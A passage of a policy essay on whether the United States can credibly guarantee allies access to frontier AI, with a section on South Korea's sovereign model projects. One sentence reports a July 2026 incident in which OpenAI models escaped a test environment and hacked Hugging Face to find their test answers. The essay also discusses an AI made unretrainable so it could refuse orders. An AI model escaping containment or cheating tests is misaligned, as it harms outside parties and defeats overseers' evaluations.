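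Keeping American chips in allied countries would be simpler still. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could house a significant number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. This arrangement is easier to imagine between allies than between the rivals they have in mind, and Leicht's data centres would create some of the same leverage. The amount at stake would have to be large, though, and a country made very rich by AI might not mind losing it.

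### Promises of restraint

A promise of restraint matters most when the protector is so far ahead that nobody can punish it for breaking it. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival, and much of their reasoning also applies to allies.

They adapt Fearon's signals to this case. Money spent up front proves nothing here, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it was dominant, and so would gladly pay the same price. A public pledge can hold back an aggressive government only if breaking it costs at least as much as dominance is worth to that government:

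**m ≥ V**

A pledge will not restrain a protector that would gain much more from dominance than it would lose by breaking the pledge, for example if the gain is 100 and the loss of reputation is 5 on the same scale. Voters may also replace a government that intended to keep its pledge with one that does not.

American voters would probably mind a broken promise to Japan more than one to China, so m is larger for an ally. But the paper's main reason for reassuring adversaries is to stop them from starting a war before the United States becomes dominant. Allies are unlikely to do that, so Washington has less to gain from reassuring them.

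Patell and Guest propose, among other measures, writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. Such a model would refuse if an official asked it to plan a cyberattack on an allied government. However, developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train them away. An ally would also need to know that no secret model lacked the rule, and that a model that followed the rule would not help build a successor that didn't.

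Davidson wants superintelligence itself to refuse to crush middle powers. The main objection, which Davidson raises, is that this would bind the United States only if it could not retrain, replace or destroy the system, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Checking that the United States could not do any of these things would be like predicting who would win a civil war. Davidson more modestly asks that Washington disclose the specifications of powerful models used in government, and that military AI obey international law.

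Institutional checks rely on people instead. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, telling Congress more about secret AI weapons, and giving it more say over the use of force. A law that does the last of these would be hard to draft. A 2014 war powers bill, which did not pass, defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and finish in an hour. Such checks would also give control to Congress but not to allies, and war powers would not cover a threat to withdraw models during a tariff dispute.

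These measures can still help an ally that is unsure how events will go. If the ally sees a 10 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead, and a 20 percent chance that it would then abuse that lead, the overall risk of abuse is 2 percent. If the measures halve the 20 percent chance, the overall risk falls to 1 percent, even though none of them alone would restrain a determined president.

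Hardware could make some promises harder to break. Aarne and Petrie separate balance-of-power guarantees, which keep any state from getting too far ahead, from sovereignty guarantees, which let the leader advance but stop it from threatening others. A balance-of-power guarantee might cap the computing used in training or require the leader to share its models. A sovereignty guarantee might bar weapons that undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did something similar until the United States withdrew in 2002. Leaders will prefer to offer sovereignty guarantees because these require them to give up less. Aarne and Petrie think states further behind may push for balance-of-power guarantees while they still have leverage.

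The technical limits are serious:

- **Trust in the design.** A government could hide a weakness in the security processor. Rival blocs might each supply one and let the chip work only when the two agree, but they would still need a sealed casing that both trusted.
- **Leaks.** Breaking into a single chip might be enough to steal the model on it.
- **Inspection.** If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, a batch of 1,000 tampered chips would have about a 63 percent chance of being caught.
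- **Judgement.** A chip can count calculations, but it may not even be able to tell that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.

The full system may take several years to develop and would have to account for the powerful chips already in use without the lock.

### Building frontier AI together

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would build frontier AI jointly. It is modelled on the F-35 programme, where a partner's tier depended on its contribution and determined how much technology it received and when it got the aircraft. The AI partnership would order a future generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot, and give every partner access to it. If the pilot worked, the partnership would grow and gradually absorb other projects.

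Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. In Belfield's judgement, the partnership is best on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. One argument for the partnership has weakened since 2024, because American companies have so far raised the money for frontier AI themselves. But the partnership would still make it hard for Washington to secretly plan a surprise attack with a joint system, because it would have to win over the other partners. Taking part therefore helps the partners restrain Washington as well as gain access to the system.

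Allies would have less control over the partnership than the word "joint" suggests. Belfield expects Washington to reject any voting system that could block or outvote it, which is the problem that defeated NATO's Multilateral Force. The United States would therefore consult allies but make the decisions itself, and it would also host and guard the computers. A dissatisfied ally could object or leave. Belfield separately discusses chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. That would give each ally a veto, which Washington would probably resist.

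Partners have lost their places in such projects before, as Britain did when the United States ended their joint wartime work on the atomic bomb. In 2019 Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, although Turkish companies were making parts for the jet. An ally would be safer if it received a permanent copy of each model as it was finished. Belfield thinks allies could also threaten to start a project without the United States, but calls this very much a second-best option.

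The table sets each arrangement beside its closest nuclear precedent.

| Arrangement | Promises it supports | Control the ally gains | How the protector could renege | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing allied body | All three, weakly | None | Declare an emergency and skip the meeting | Nuclear Planning Group; Nuclear Consultative Group |
| Legal guarantee | Access | None, but time to prepare if it includes notice | Repeal or waive it, or supply a weaker model | Three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
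| Hosted access or expiring copy | Access, defence | Positive control until the order or the licence date | Order a shutdown or refuse renewal | American bombs with coded locks in Europe |
| Permanent copy or full weights | Access, defence | Positive control over one model | Withhold the next model | Britain's Trident missiles |
| Chip leverage | Access | None directly | Absorb the cost, or threaten to withdraw military protection | Host countries' limits on American bases |
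| Kill switch or mutual licence | Access, restraint | Negative control over American computing | Disable the switch or build elsewhere | None; allies never had a veto over the American arsenal |
| Model specifications and checks by Congress | Restraint | None | Retrain the model or change the law | Limits on missile defence, 1972–2002 |
| Hardware guarantees | All three | Depends on the agreed rules | Use chips without the lock | Coded locks, applied to the owner as well |
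| Joint development | All three | A say, and the right to leave | Expel a partner or restrict its access | The wartime bomb project; the Multilateral Force |

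## Could a doubting ally build its own advanced AI instead?

Most of the arrangements that might make an AI umbrella credible would leave the strongest models under American control. An ally that trusts none of these arrangements can try to train its own model. It would not have to leave a treaty first, as it would to build a nuclear bomb, but it would need chips, electricity, researchers and money in amounts that only the United States and China have so far brought together.

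### How far behind the allies start

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimated that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Epoch AI, cited earlier, estimates the American share at 72 percent, so the 75 percent figure is still about right. It estimates China's share at only about 10 percent, but the two estimates count different things, so the difference does not show that China's share has fallen.

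Europe's position also seems to have changed little. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) reports that Europe has roughly a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and that a substantial gap will remain through 2030 on current plans. If the American share is 72 percent, Europe's is about 7 percent. The older 5 percent figure covered only the EU, which leaves out Britain and Norway.

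The entry price rises every year. Abecassis and colleagues projected what the leading developer would spend on its largest training run and its largest computer cluster:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are projected from past cost growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters, and they exclude researchers' pay. Other forecasts are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A developer also has to pay for failed experiments and several runs a year, and then for the next generation of models.

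Money and chips alone are not enough. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta had plenty of both but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers who have moved away, such as a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. It therefore measures how many people allies could try to lure home, which is far more than they employ.

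Electricity is another limit, since no single European site can power a frontier training run or will be able to soon. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think allies could overcome this with distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model. Nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models, and distributed training would not give Europe more chips.

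Europe plans to get more chips by building "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027. Brookings now expects the first to start operating around mid-2028. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for at least €20 billion from investors. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI.

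The delay matters because the leading clusters keep growing. Suppose a gigafactory would match the best American cluster on the day the EU orders it, but opens two years later. If the cost of the best cluster grows 1.9-fold each year, it would by then be 3.6 times as high.

### The case for building together

The cost of running an AI model rises with use, but the cost of training it is the same however many people use it. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for a joint project on this. If ten countries split the cost of the leading cluster projected for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion, less than South Korea plans to invest in its own project.

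They call the possible members "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with serious AI talent, data and computing power but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They do not list members, though most of the computing power they count on is European. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting with a small group and expanding. Sweden, for example, could bring low-carbon electricity and researchers while others brought chips or specialised data. Hatz also co-wrote the 2025 blueprint, and the post for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre presents the same plan, so the two are not independent proposals.

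The partnership would bring enough talent together at a few central sites and spread some of its computing across the members. Countries would contribute money, chips, data or people and receive rights to the models in return, possibly in proportion to their contributions, following the example of the European physics laboratory CERN. Appointed managers would run the work without waiting for every government to agree.

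Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether members would license the models, use them through a central service or publish them. The choice would matter a great deal to an ally that took this route out of distrust. If the model ran only in a French data centre, South Korea would depend on Paris instead of Washington. If every member held the weights, each would have positive control, but any of them could leak the model or use it in ways the others opposed. NATO's Multilateral Force failed over a similar question. Abecassis and colleagues argue that governments with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model than a single government would. This is a fair point about a blanket cut-off, but it is less reassuring to a member that the others want to punish.

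They expect the partnership to produce models at or near the frontier but do not say how many months behind it would be. A rough estimate is possible. Suppose the leader's effective computing power, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year, and the partnership knows the same methods but has only 1/R as much. Its lag in years is then:

**L = ln R / ln g**

Spending on leading training runs grows about 2.4 times a year. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed every eight months, as in the estimate cited earlier, they multiply that growth by about 2.8 a year, so g is roughly 6.8. With a tenth of America's computing power, the partnership would be about 14 months behind.

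This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a well-run project. The same formula puts China, with about a seventh of America's computing power, a year behind, yet its best downloadable model trails by about three months. Followers can concentrate their chips on fewer projects and copy what works, including by training on a stronger model's answers. But a partnership of ten governments would have to build a company with the skills that Chinese companies already have.

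Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that a country that only buys access has no say in how developers train and test advanced models, even if it is never cut off, while a member of a partnership would. They cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to their test. They concede that a partnership would not be safer by default.

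### The case against

Leicht agrees that middle powers need frontier AI but thinks trying to build it is the wrong way to get it. The most ambitious projects outside the United States and China, he writes, promise to match the capacity America had last year. He also doubts that allies can find a cheaper method that avoids the race for chips, because searching for new methods also takes a lot of computing, and the leading companies have introduced several without losing their lead. Tom Davidson of Forethought also thinks catching up is too hard and favors bargaining with Washington instead.

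Leicht's more original worry is about projects that partly succeed. A country that ignores AI will get a shock and can then change course. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will hear that things are going well, wait another year, and find it politically hard to admit the mistake. It may also force its hospitals and companies to use the weaker product to keep the champion in business. The country would then bear any economic loss from that every day to guard against a cut-off that might never happen.

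Chinese developers are the best evidence against the claim that followers cannot keep up. According to Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China combined have more computing power than China. That total includes countries that would never join a partnership and data centres that American companies own, so the allies' usable share is much smaller. Still, a shortage of chips looks like less of an obstacle to a pooled effort than to a national one. Leicht's doubts about whether governments can run such a project well are harder to answer.

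His alternative is for allies to import models under government agreements like those described earlier, and to share one developer slightly behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a fallback. When he wrote, an outright cut-off seemed a distant possibility, and he thought it would ruin the credibility of any country that tried it. Washington has since imposed one, and NATO went on using American AI. The fallback is therefore more valuable than he thought, though his argument about cost still holds.

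### Enough to bargain and switch

Brookings recommends modular sovereignty, which would give allies enough capacity to bargain with suppliers and switch between them. It would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where it matters who operates the system and under which country's law. American companies are less dominant in these areas than in chatbots, although China is already strong in robotics.

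The cost would still be several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely public programmes total tens of billions. Brookings proposes closing part of the gap through public purchasing, since EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If governments committed part of that to allied AI suppliers, the suppliers could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did with its first customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, is a counterexample because it set standards for years but had little capital and no product of its own.

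By the earlier arithmetic, a partial effort can make sense. With a harm of 10 and trust of 0.8, relying on American AI carried an expected loss of 2 a year. If a second-best model would prevent 60 percent of the harm, it would reduce that loss by 1.2 a year, while a frontier model of the ally's own would eliminate it. The ally should therefore pay up to 1.2 a year for the second-best model, but only another 0.8 a year to move up to a frontier model, even though that step is by far the more expensive one.

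Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, goes further and would skip the national model. Ito chairs Sakana AI, a company whose interests fit this view. He argues that a country able to switch quickly between several models is harder to coerce, because losing any one of them matters less. It would also need its own experts to judge which models are good and safe. But switching between American suppliers would not protect a country from an order that covers them all, and the best models from elsewhere are Chinese.

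Europe is already dividing its systems along these lines. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says full technological sovereignty is unachievable and predicts that Europe will move national security data to home-grown systems while its businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, and Germany's has also changed supplier. Neither change involved a frontier model, which would be much harder to replace.

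### South Korea tries both

South Korea began a national AI model project in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages, giving more chips to those that remained.

The results were good for the money. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that in August a model from the startup Motif ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest rank for a model from any country except the United States and China. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway, because the judges gave more weight to practical use. Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, each with about 1,000 Nvidia chips from the government.

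The goal was still moving out of reach. After Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, South Korean officials acknowledged that the competition had changed, and in October they announced a separate frontier project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) as a shareholder, so that the public can share any returns. The project is meant to make Korea more independent, but 83 percent of the public money, 3.9 trillion won, would buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips from the American company Nvidia. The other 800 billion won would buy training data.

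Companies would have to contribute 11 trillion won of the 16 trillion won total, according to Seo (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The total is about $12 billion, a little more than the projected cost of the leading cluster of 2027 and less than 2 percent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. An opposition lawmaker asked whether the government would pressure companies to contribute and whether one group would end up with a monopoly.

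The project should start in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The older project will continue but shift towards models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the older project has a future, because companies and ministries will use the frontier model if there is one. Others worry that nobody will buy either model. Industry and academics want the government, which is putting 9.4 trillion won into AI in 2027, to become an early customer for Korean models, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 3 December 2026).

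In an interview published by Ahn (2026), South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it was unrealistic to compete with the United States as an equal in AI, but that Korea could aim to come close to China's best open models. South Korea can already download those models for free, but it still has reasons to build its own. Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights. Korean engineers would also know what went into a Korean model, which matters if it is to guard a power grid against North Korean hackers, because China backs North Korea's government. And the country would keep people who know how to train the next model.

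The security aims are fairly new. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* found in 2025 that the country's AI strategy and law focused more on industry and safety than on national security. Ryu now calls the planned frontier model a national security and strategic asset, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the country needs it partly to respond to cyber threats.

The government has been more guarded about its access to American models. In October, Bae and Ryu justified the project by pointing to Mythos and the pace of progress, without accusing Washington of anything. But Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fear of losing foreign models sped up a plan for a Korean cybersecurity model. The June cut-off cannot fully explain the larger project, because the ministry sent a draft budget to the finance authorities on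 29 May, two weeks before the cut-off. The ministry has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how large the project was then.

Korean companies have meanwhile moved closer to American suppliers. In September, Samsung SDS became the first Korean firm to reach the "Select" tier of Anthropic's partner network (Jung 2026, *Samsung SDS becomes Anthropic's first Korean Select partner*). This is much like Seoul's nuclear policy of relying on the American promise of protection while acquiring skills that would help if the promise failed.

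### How it differs from building a bomb

An ally that can afford to build one strong AI model could still be unable to afford independence, because models go out of date much faster than bombs and it would have to keep paying for new ones. The 16 trillion won for frontier AI is a little over half the reported price of South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines should still be at sea in the 2060s, while a model trained in 2027 will be out of date by 2028. If spending on the leading training run keeps multiplying by 2.4 each year, an ally that wants to keep its place will have to spend almost six times as much after two years.

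The dangers also come at different times. A state building a bomb is most exposed just before it finishes, when an enemy may attack. An enemy is unlikely to bomb a Korean data centre for training a model about as good as one that anyone can download. But an AI programme never finishes, so it remains exposed to the loss of its chip supply.

South Korea's Park Chung-hee and Taiwan's leaders tried to hide their nuclear work from Washington, and its discovery damaged trust. Seoul announced its AI project at a press conference, and could hardly have hidden an order for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips from the American government. Being open about the project avoids a similar loss of trust, but it also gives Washington more time to object.

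A small, old-fashioned arsenal can still deter an enemy, but how useful a second-best AI model is depends on the task. It may work very well for translating documents or sorting hospital records. In cyber defence, a Korean model close to China's best open ones would roughly match the tools North Korea can download, but not the private models an attacker might steal or misuse. Leicht thinks a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an intolerable security deficit. On that view, South Korea would still need American models to defend against its most dangerous enemies, even if its own project succeeded.

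### What Washington might do about it

Washington threatened to cut off South Korea's aid and reactor finance over its nuclear programme. According to Brookings, if a group of allies built their own AI capacity, Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining, or invoke Section 232, a trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds.

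The draft State Department letter about "duplicative initiatives" is the most direct evidence of American opposition so far. According to Brookings, the draft was addressed to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, and it told them that joining Pax Silica was a commitment, not a subscription. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July, which Kazakhstan had joined after signing up to Pax Silica. If Washington sends the letter, its wording could also cover a project involving only allies.

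The American reaction will probably depend on how an ally builds its own AI. Washington opposed allied nuclear weapons because it wanted fewer nuclear powers and fewer ways to be drawn into a war. A Korean model trained on Nvidia chips brings in American revenue, and Washington could stop the next one by withholding chips. A joint project that bought fewer American chips, or that gave its members a common position in trade talks, would threaten that revenue and control. Allies therefore face a trade-off, because Washington is likely to tolerate the kinds of independence it can most easily end.

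Refusing to sell the chips would be more effective than most of the threats Washington made over nuclear weapons, because an ally's programme could not continue at the same scale without them. It would also confirm the fear that leads allies to build their own AI. As noted earlier, a threat works only if the difficulty it adds to independence outweighs the loss of trust. Losing the chips would add a lot of difficulty, so Washington could probably stop a national project. But an ally that had lost both its chips and its trust in Washington would have a stronger reason to turn to China for chips and for a partner it could trust.
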